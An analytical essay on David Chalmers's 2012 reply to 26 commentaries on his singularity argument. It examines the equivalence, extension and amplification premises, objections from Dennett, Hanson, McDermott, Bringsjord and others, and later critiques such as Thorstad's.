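# David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators" (2012)

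## The 2010 argument and the 26 commentaries

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) published *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 19, pages 141–167). In it he answered 26 commentaries that the journal had collected on his earlier paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He had argued in that paper that artificial systems far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries unless something specific prevents it.

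Chalmers uses "singularity" or "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. He gives the most space to the argument that this will happen. The rest of the reply covers how to manage such an event, machine consciousness, and whether a person could survive uploading, the transfer of a mind from brain to computer.

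### From Good to the target article

The reasoning comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers adds a step to explain why the machine could improve on itself and not merely on human work. If humans built the machine, it lies within the range of what humans can design. The machine can design something beyond that range, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and if every machine does what it can, each will be more intelligent than the one before.

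The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that John von Neumann had talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge had used the word himself in 1983. He thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

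Others used "singularity" in a sense closer to the mathematical one. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 considered what happens if computing speed doubles with every two years of design work and the designers are programs running on the new computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Physical limits would also prevent speed from becoming infinite. He uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion Good described, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

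Writers still use "singularity" in different ways. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls Good's process recursive self-improvement and reserves "singularity" for a model in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. He shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. Chalmers could count such growth as a singularity, but Ord would not.

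Academics mostly ignored Good's article, and discussion continued in internet forums, popular books and workshops. Chalmers took up the idea as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s. In the target article, he wanted to state the argument rigorously enough that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

### The three premises

The argument runs as follows.

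1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He stipulates that behaviour determines how intelligent a system is, so the argument does not depend on whether machines understand or feel anything. He also stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster.

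Chalmers supports the first premise with the prospect of simulating a brain and the fact that evolution produced intelligence. He supports the second by noting that people usually improve a technology soon after they have it. He bases the third on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which may add a century or so. Chalmers made these limits loose on purpose. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance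 of its arriving before 2100 at over one half. In the reply he repeatedly relies on the timescale of centuries.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that anyone with a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater can therefore be situational, such as a disaster or a lack of resources, or motivational, where the potential creators are unwilling or somebody stops them.

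For Chalmers, a defeater must prevent an existing capacity from being used, so "absent defeaters" does not make his conclusion trivial. If anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. One could show in the same way that, absent defeaters, somebody will build a perpetual motion machine, with the laws of thermodynamics as the defeater. Under Chalmers's definition those laws are not a defeater, because nobody has the capacity to build such a machine. Likewise, if intelligence cannot rise more than a little above the human level, or if humans cannot design minds, those limits are not defeaters and the argument is wrong.

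Chalmers concedes in a footnote that his definition is unclear about shortages of resources. A shortage might count as an unfavourable circumstance, or it might show that the capacity was never there. He thinks this matters little for his purposes, but a critic who expects the process to run out of hardware or energy cannot tell from the definition whether she disagrees with him.

### The symposium

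In his *Introduction*, guest editor Uziel Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on the plan for the symposium at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. Twenty-eight people wrote the 26 commentaries: nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, and eleven others, including an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist and a psychiatrist. Chalmers sorted them by attitude.

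| Attitude to a singularity | Chalmers's count | Commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Think it likely | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Sympathetic | about 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Steinhart, Shulman and Bostrom, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | about 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

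This list of 25 leaves out the philosopher Richard Brown, whose commentary is about consciousness. The categories are also rough. According to Awret, Hanson, whom Chalmers lists as a sceptic, accepts all three premises, while McCorduck, whom Chalmers lists as sympathetic, expects structural obstacles.

Chalmers complains that only three of the seven full sceptics (Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky) engage his premises in detail. He is a little hard on the other four, since the editor, Awret, connects objections from three of them to specific parts of the argument. Awret reads Greenfield and Heylighen as rejecting two steps in the argument for the first premise. He reads Aleksander as suggesting that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, which directly challenges the third premise.

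Researchers are still divided over whether recursive improvement is possible, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Is the subject worth the time?

Chalmers reports that two commentators, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think other problems deserve more attention than the singularity. McDermott would put environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war first, and Dennett would put our dependence on the internet first. Chalmers treats this as a logical mistake, and he is right that one topic being more important does not make another unimportant. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the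 environment. The hundred may achieve nothing, but nobody can judge that without first doing some of the thinking.

The 1% is a supposition, and Chalmers does not derive the hundred people from it. He hardly needs to, since almost any view of the stakes would support such a small demand. But Dennett was also complaining about distraction, and the small number is less of an answer to that, because a hundred thinkers can take up the attention of many more listeners. Dennett returned to this complaint in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), published on the website Edge, where he argued that the alarm diverts people from a more pressing danger, that of "abdicating control to artificial agents that can't think". The essay lists Chalmers with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the "illustrious converts" who make the story hard to laugh off. Chalmers does not address in his reply whether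 one worry really crowds out the other, which is an empirical question.

### Measuring intelligence

Dennett's one objection to the argument itself is that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replies that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously. He adds that if somebody supplied a less human-centred measure, the argument might go through on that one as well. Either way, he says, Dennett has given no reason to deny a premise.

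However, I.Q. tests and similar tests might track what people care about in humans but not in other systems. Chalmers himself had argued in 2010 that abilities that go together in people need not go together in artificial systems. In a later conversation with Dennett, Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he called all the human minds so far "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The larger that space is, the less reason there is to trust tests designed for humans to work across it.

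Chalmers gives his better answer in the target article and does not repeat it in the reply. There he restates the argument without referring to intelligence. He takes some ability G, such as programming, and defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system can give to a system it creates. He assumes that humans can create a system with more G than they have, and that from then on, a system with more G than another has a G′ that is greater by at least the same ratio. If the first creation has δ times the human level of G, it can create a system with at least δ times its own level, and after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. With gains of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers also assumes that a high enough G guarantees any given level of some ability H that people care about, perhaps some kind of reasoning, so an explosion in G would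 bring an explosion in H.

Dennett's objection doesn't apply to this version, because nobody has to measure intelligence. The argument now depends on the claims that G amplifies itself, which is the proportionality thesis again, and that increasing G also increases H. Chalmers regards the second claim as a substantive open question, and finds it more plausible when H is scientific ability than when H is happiness.

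A current sceptic, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that standard IQ tests miss the capacity to choose worthwhile goals and to judge when to abandon them. He asks whether AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, is more intelligent than its engineers because it beats them. In Chalmers's terms, Klainerman is questioning which abilities accompany G.

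Defenders of the singularity have also moved away from the word "intelligence". *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, defines the hypothesis in terms of a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Ord observes that recent models often track the computational efficiency of AI, which avoids the "extremely thorny" problem of measuring intelligence. But he adds that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. Dennett's difficulty therefore matters to anyone who wants to quantify an intelligence explosion, although it gives no reason to reject a premise of Chalmers's argument.

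### Is the conclusion too weak?

The economist Robin Hanson objects that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be significant. He agrees that vast increases in mental capacity are coming, but thinks existing trends will produce them anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and cultural development increases mental capacity further.

Chalmers answers that Hanson has ignored the time limit. A gain of three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points over 300 years. IQ scales usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the average person three centuries from now would score 190 by today's norms, six standard deviations above the current average. On a normal curve, roughly one person in a billion scores that high. The average person would then match the few highest scorers alive today, which is about where AI+ begins.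 AI++ would require a further gap as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. The Flynn effect would therefore reach AI+ at best, so this part of Chalmers's rebuttal works.

Chalmers grants that economic and cultural growth may be more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to produce a mouse-to-human increase in the intelligence of whole communities within centuries. Hanson himself thinks the last increase of that size took about 100,000 years. For the next to take 300 years, it would have to happen more than 300 times faster, and Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for such a speed-up.

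Chalmers is not quite fair to Hanson, who did point to a pattern. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. One more jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few months. The evidence is thin, because there are only two past jumps and Hanson doesn't explain what would cause a third. If the cause turned out to be machines that do the thinking, his trend would depend on something like Chalmers's mechanism and could hardly make it redundant. Chalmers probably has the stronger position, but he has not answered the argument Hanson made.

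Chalmers also could not answer Hanson by saying that smarter humans are the wrong kind of thing. The target article describes machines that create more intelligent machines, but the reply refers to "systems" instead, and Chalmers explains in a footnote that he wants to allow for an explosion in humans through enhancement. In 2010 he had already counted people with brain implants as artificial for the purposes of the argument, though he expected enhancement of the biological brain to be at best a first stage. The premises are still about AI, however. If drugs or genetic engineering alone produced a runaway series of ever more intelligent people, that would be a singularity by the reply's definition, but the conclusion that there will be AI++ might still not come true.

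## Reaching and passing human-level AI

In the target article, Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise, that there will be human-level AI. One starts from the brain and the other from evolution, and neither requires anyone to know how to program intelligence.

### Emulation and evolution

The emulation argument has three steps: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and if they emulate it there will be AI. By "machine" Chalmers means a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and every organ of the body seems to be one. He supports the second step by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, and therefore anything made of them. The third step is nearly true by definition, because an emulation approximately reproduces the brain's patterns of behaviour and he measures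 intelligence by behaviour.

A dualist could still reject the first step by holding that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong version. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he thinks a machine could probably reproduce its role, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

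The evolutionary argument is that a mechanical process without foresight produced human-level intelligence, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster than evolution did.

### Understanding, bodies and culture

Three of the full sceptics think AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. As Chalmers reads them, the missing element is understanding for the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, embodiment for the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, and culture for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Chalmers replies that he never equated intelligence with information processing. He adds that if a critic replaces "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument, there is still reason to think that people can build a system with human-level understanding and then improve on it.

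This substitution is harder than Chalmers suggests. Awret reports that Greenfield considers consciousness crucial for understanding. If understanding is something that underlies behaviour, no definition can guarantee that an emulation has it, and Chalmers must rely on his separate view that a copy of the brain's internal organisation would also have a mind. But he doesn't need the substitution, because his stipulation about behaviour already covers a system that only acts as if it understood.

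Bodies and culture are less of a problem for Chalmers, because builders can supply both. The AI can have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or the emulation can include a physical and cultural environment as well as a brain. Chalmers admits that the larger simulation might need more resources. Language models have since absorbed much of human culture from writing, which takes fewer resources than simulating a society. Heylighen also suggests that a shortage of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it levels off. Chalmers replies that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem, since Heylighen's only reason for expecting a shortage is that values need such an environment.

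The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objects that existing AI is a long way from human level, and that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replies that the distance may be a reason to doubt forecasts of years or perhaps decades, but hardly forecasts of centuries. He adds that people could copy a brain by brute force without complete self-knowledge, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution or machine learning might also take a route quite unlike human thought. Since 2012, engineers have built very capable learning systems without a complete psychology of humans, or even a good account of how the systems themselves work, which supports his reply about self-knowledge.

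### Complexity

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argues that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon, and that evolution may have needed more complexity than anyone can reproduce. According to Awret, Plotnitsky also denies that simulations can approximate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, a claim Chalmers relied on in 2010.

Chalmers doesn't defend that claim in the reply, and his argument doesn't need it. Plotnitsky suggests that making an exact copy of a human being might require rerunning the history of the universe. Chalmers answers that an exact copy is unnecessary. A simulation only has to match the brain's essential components to within roughly the range of ordinary background noise. It would then do the kind of thing the person might have done, even if not exactly what the person would have done.

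Greenfield objects that neurons are not fixed parts, because they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers agrees that a simulation would have to include the chemistry that makes this possible. He calls the extra detail a difference in degree and not in kind, which is right if the chemistry follows laws a computer can simulate. Awret reports that Greenfield thinks the brain is non-computational. If she is right, adding detail won't help, but the adaptability of neurons alone does not show that the brain is non-computational.

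Chalmers expects that by 2100 people will simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its environment, which puts a full emulation at about 2300. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and they are deliberately conservative. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested that emulation might take only decades, which Chalmers doubted. He needs the timescale of centuries because, on his figures, the emulation argument does not support a forecast for 2050.

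Critics still raise the complexity objection. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024) replies that they show a perfect model to be impossible only in practice and with current mathematics, and that an imperfect one may be good enough. Chalmers had already made the latter point when discussing background noise.

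Chalmers is less sure that AI could be reached through evolution, because hundreds of millions of years of natural selection involve far more complexity than a single brain. He points out that engineers need only a process that is similar in the relevant respects, not a repeat of the whole history. He has no decisive argument that such a process is within reach, but he would be surprised if it were not.

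### The selection effect

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) raise a subtler problem with the evolutionary argument. They compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence with the possibility that it takes such luck that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who looks into the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because planets without intelligence have no one to ask it. We therefore can't use the fact that humans evolved to decide which possibility is true. If intelligence took luck on that scale, engineers have no reason to expect that they can repeat what evolution did.

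One remedy depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find that you exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so you should think tails is a hundred times more likely than heads. The rival approach uses only the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who do exist. On this approach, you should still think heads and tails are equally likely.

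The self-indication assumption, applied to planets, favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces so many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under the same assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny prior probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Chalmers says he is "fairly sympathetic" to the assumption, which is weak support for one that would outweigh almost any biological evidence against easy evolution.

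For the other remedy, Shulman and Bostrom look at animals that developed complex abilities separately, because the selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are further cases, though they share more recent ancestors with us. If these abilities had needed extraordinary luck, we would not expect to see them several times on one planet.

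This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and no other living species has reached the human level. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last stretch from crows and octopuses to humans is the hard part, or the common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

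The timing of evolution helps to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose the path to intelligence includes several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, the period left over is on average about as long as the gaps between the steps. More hard steps therefore mean less time left over, and the Earth seems to have about a billion years left. With seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. Shulman and Bostrom use this model to infer that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. But they also report the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that humans' late appearance in the Earth's habitable life is evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

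Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument, but they are more pessimistic about repeating evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of the world's nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. A century of progress at the rate computers were then improving would add about fifteen orders of magnitude, barely enough to reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. This might save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, and Shulman and Bostrom give no basis for choosing between these figures.

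Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of the doubts about complexity and observer selection effects, and rests the premise mainly on the emulation argument, noting that one sound argument is enough. This concession is reasonable, though the computing estimate, which he doesn't mention, is a better reason for it than the selection effect.

### From AI to AI+

The concession creates a problem that Chalmers does not discuss. He had supported the extension premise, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, by appealing to extendible methods, which can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. If people create AI by such a method, they will soon be able to improve the method and produce AI+. This is true by definition, so the premise depends on whether people will create AI by an extendible method. Chalmers observes that better sex does not produce more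 intelligent babies, so biological reproduction, the standard way of making intelligence, is an example of a method that is not obviously extendible.

In 2010 Chalmers admitted that brain emulation is not clearly extendible either. Past a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. He said that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+" and that some other path would have to supplement it. His preferred argument for reaching human-level AI therefore relies on the method least suited to going beyond it.

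Chalmers could answer that engineers would be able to run emulated researchers on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. He expected one of these approaches to lead to an extendible method soon. This is plausible given decades of work, but it is a further prediction about research and does not follow from the definition. An opponent could object that humans are already near a peak of possible intelligence, or that human designers can create minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers found neither idea very plausible. A small improvement is enough for AI+, so the method does not have to extend without limit, as McDermott supposed it did.

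### Bringsjord's argument from computability

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who also builds AI systems, tries to refute the argument with the theory of computation. He uses "M2" for the level of Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. A system at level M3 could solve problems that no program can, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. His main argument, as Chalmers reports it, is that systems at M2 can never create systems at M3, so a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also argues that humans are at M3 while AI is confined to M2, so AI can't even reach human level.

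Chalmers answers Bringsjord's main argument by separating intelligence from computational class. If humans are in class M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and the class may have plenty of room for intelligence above Einstein's. Bringsjord gives no reason to think otherwise. This is enough to defeat the argument for anyone who thinks a computer could do everything the brain does.

Chalmers adds that the theory rules out creation only when a machine has nothing to work with except its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no program can reproduce, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might assemble an M3 machine from them. That is a fair point about what the theorem covers, but it doesn't show that an AI would know what to assemble.

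The claim that humans are at M3 needs separate support. Chalmers says Bringsjord gives none in the commentary but has elsewhere appealed to Gödel's theorem. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates this kind of argument, which comes from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose. For any sound computer program that proves arithmetical statements, there is a true statement the program can't prove. According to the argument, humans can see that the statement is true, so no such program can be equivalent to the human mind. The usual objection is that humans can see this only if they know the program is consistent, and they might not know that about a program complicated enough to match their own minds. Chalmers also rejects the Gödelian arguments, but in the reply he only refers readers to a paper he wrote in 1995.

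Few have been persuaded that humans exceed Turing machines. Rapaport, who wrote *Will AI Succeed?* as his side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, notes that no proof that cognition is uncomputable has won general acceptance, whereas the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable has. According to an Aarhus University profile, Bringsjord claims to have deduced that the human mind will forever be superior to computing machines, and in 2026 he was still promoting his "Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds" on his website. A less technical argument in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022) is that no known algorithm reliably produces most of what people admire in human intelligence, including creativity. But such an algorithm may still exist, and machine learning does not require its designers to know it beforehand.

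Finally, Chalmers argues that even if humans are at M3, AI need not be limited to M2. Human brains are natural systems, so whatever noncomputational process they use exists in nature, and engineers could build it into an artificial system. I. J. Good's reasoning does not require the machine to be a digital computer. This reply preserves the possibility of human-level AI but weakens the case for the timetable, because engineers would first have to discover a process nobody has identified, and a computer simulation of the brain would no longer be enough. That would be a problem for Chalmers if he needed the reply, but he has good grounds for thinking he won't.

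### The premises in late 2026

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that believers in the singularity relied on faith and had neither rational nor empirical evidence. There is now a good deal of empirical evidence about the first step, reaching human-level AI. It comes from machine learning, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2010 Chalmers did not rule out machine learning as a route. The only route he thought unlikely to succeed was direct programming, in which people write the intelligent program from scratch.

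Chalmers's forecasts look too cautious. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040, but machine-learning systems already outperform most people at programming and mathematics. He put the odds of human-level AI by 2100 at better than even, which now looks low. He also thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He probably gave hardware too little weight, since progress has depended on enormous increases in computing power as well as better algorithms.

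Whether human-level AI already exists depends partly on how one weighs a system's uneven abilities. Shulman and Bostrom predicted this difficulty in 2012, when they noted that software was already superhuman in many fields and that a machine at the human level in everything was unlikely, except perhaps a close emulation of a brain. A system can be far better than the average person at proving theorems and worse at managing a kitchen. Chalmers's definition of AI includes no rule for weighing one ability against the other. This hardly affects his argument, because the premise allows centuries for the remaining gaps to close.

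AI's development through machine learning also supports the extension premise. Chalmers expected that if AI came from machine learning, people would soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the training, and developers have been doing both for years. His worry that a more accurate emulation of a human brain would still be only as intelligent as a human does not apply to these systems. Someone who accepts human-level AI but denies AI+ would now have to explain why a method that has surpassed the best humans at one task after another should stop at the human level overall.

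## The step to superintelligence and what could block it

The amplification premise takes the argument from AI+ to AI++. In the target article, Chalmers derives it by numbering the generations of systems. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in their intelligence is δ, and one system counts as significantly more intelligent than another only if it exceeds the other by at least δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and so on. The derivation has three steps.

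1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 would fail if endless gains of δ never added up to superintelligence, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. He admits that this works only on a scale that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence, since anyone can choose a scale on which the same growth looks small.

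Nearly all the difficulty is in step 2. Suppose AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, AIₙ₋₁. If the proportionality thesis is true, AIₙ can create something significantly more intelligent than anything AIₙ₋₁ could create, including AIₙ itself. Absent defeaters, it will do so. Chalmers notes that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, for enough generations to reach AI++. He separately assumes that this will happen within decades, because he expects AI+ to run on much faster hardware than the brain.

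### Steady gains and shrinking gains

If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. To fit them into thirty years, a new generation would have to appear about every seven months.

Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... approaches about 1.21, so intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

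Returns can also diminish without intelligence reaching a ceiling. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the square root of the level already reached, so that it falls to 5% at four times the starting level and to 1% at a hundred times. Intelligence then grows without limit, but takes about 180 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level, which is more than a century at seven months per generation. Such a slowdown would make the "within decades" claim false without ruling out AI++.

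### McDermott's objections

According to Chalmers, McDermott calls the argument unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answers that McDermott overlooks the definition of δ. If δ is 10%, a system only 5% more intelligent than its creator does not count as the next in the series, so a series that meets Chalmers's definition cannot level off.

That is logically correct, but it doesn't remove the worry. In the shrinking case there would be an AI₁ but never an AI₂, so the doubt applies to step 2 rather than step 3. Chalmers partly grants this. He says one can still question whether the next system will appear, though he thinks McDermott's formal point gives no reason to. It is more charitable to read McDermott as questioning just that, and in 2010 Chalmers himself had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

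McDermott also objects that no method is extendible without limit, but Chalmers needs extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+. After that, Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. A designer who makes only small improvements may get stuck at a local peak, where no small change helps, but one who understands the range of possible designs can see a better one further away and jump to it. McDermott does not discuss this "hill-leaping". It could get designers out of a dead end, although there may be no better design within their reach.

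McDermott also argued from complexity theory that there is no extendible method if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. P ≠ NP means that for some problems no program can always find an answer in a reasonable time, even though checking a proposed answer is quick. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that he had set the standard too high. His definition requires the improved programs to solve ever larger cases of these hard problems efficiently, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Their answer succeeds, because humans can't solve the hard cases efficiently either, yet some humans are far more able than others.

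Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. McDermott had said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thinks it would be just as surprising if that minimum were close to the maximum, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution has covered only a small part of it.

Chalmers adds that speed and numbers might be enough even if better algorithms were not. He says a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. But he had stipulated that greater speed alone does not make a system more intelligent, so this being would be something close to AI++, not AI++ itself. The example also leaves out much of the Manhattan Project's work, such as building plants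 to separate uranium and waiting for experimental results, which could not be done in a second however fast the being thought.

Chalmers is also cautious about the claims of two allies. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber says that his Gödel machines, programs that would rewrite their own code, are well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replies that their implementation lags far behind the theory. The physicist Frank Tipler argues that the laws of physics require artificial intelligence to manage the final collapse of the universe. Chalmers answers that most physicists would dispute the premises, and that AI no more intelligent than humans might be enough.

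### The case for proportionality

Chalmers says he was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thinks the success of his argument may largely depend. Awret finds a hint of the issue in Aleksander. Chalmers's 2010 defence of the thesis was short. He thought a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence he pointed to Alan Turing, whose design ability was not very far above the average person's, but who helped produce the computer while the average person produced nothing comparable.

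The best challenge Chalmers reports came from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. Suppose we teach someone to be a better teacher than any who now exists. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and by Good's reasoning a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow, yet hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train the superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how far the process could go. Defenders of the singularity can reply that AI designers are free to change the "brain" they are working on, but this removes only the last of these possible obstacles. The parody shows that the form of Good's argument does not justify his "unquestionably". The argument also needs evidence that designing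 AI has the returns that teaching lacks.

In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single case from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms are right, and they leave Chalmers with little positive evidence for the thesis.

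Thorstad also gives five reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and requires extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program can run faster and the rest can't, the program can become at most ten times faster.
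- Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

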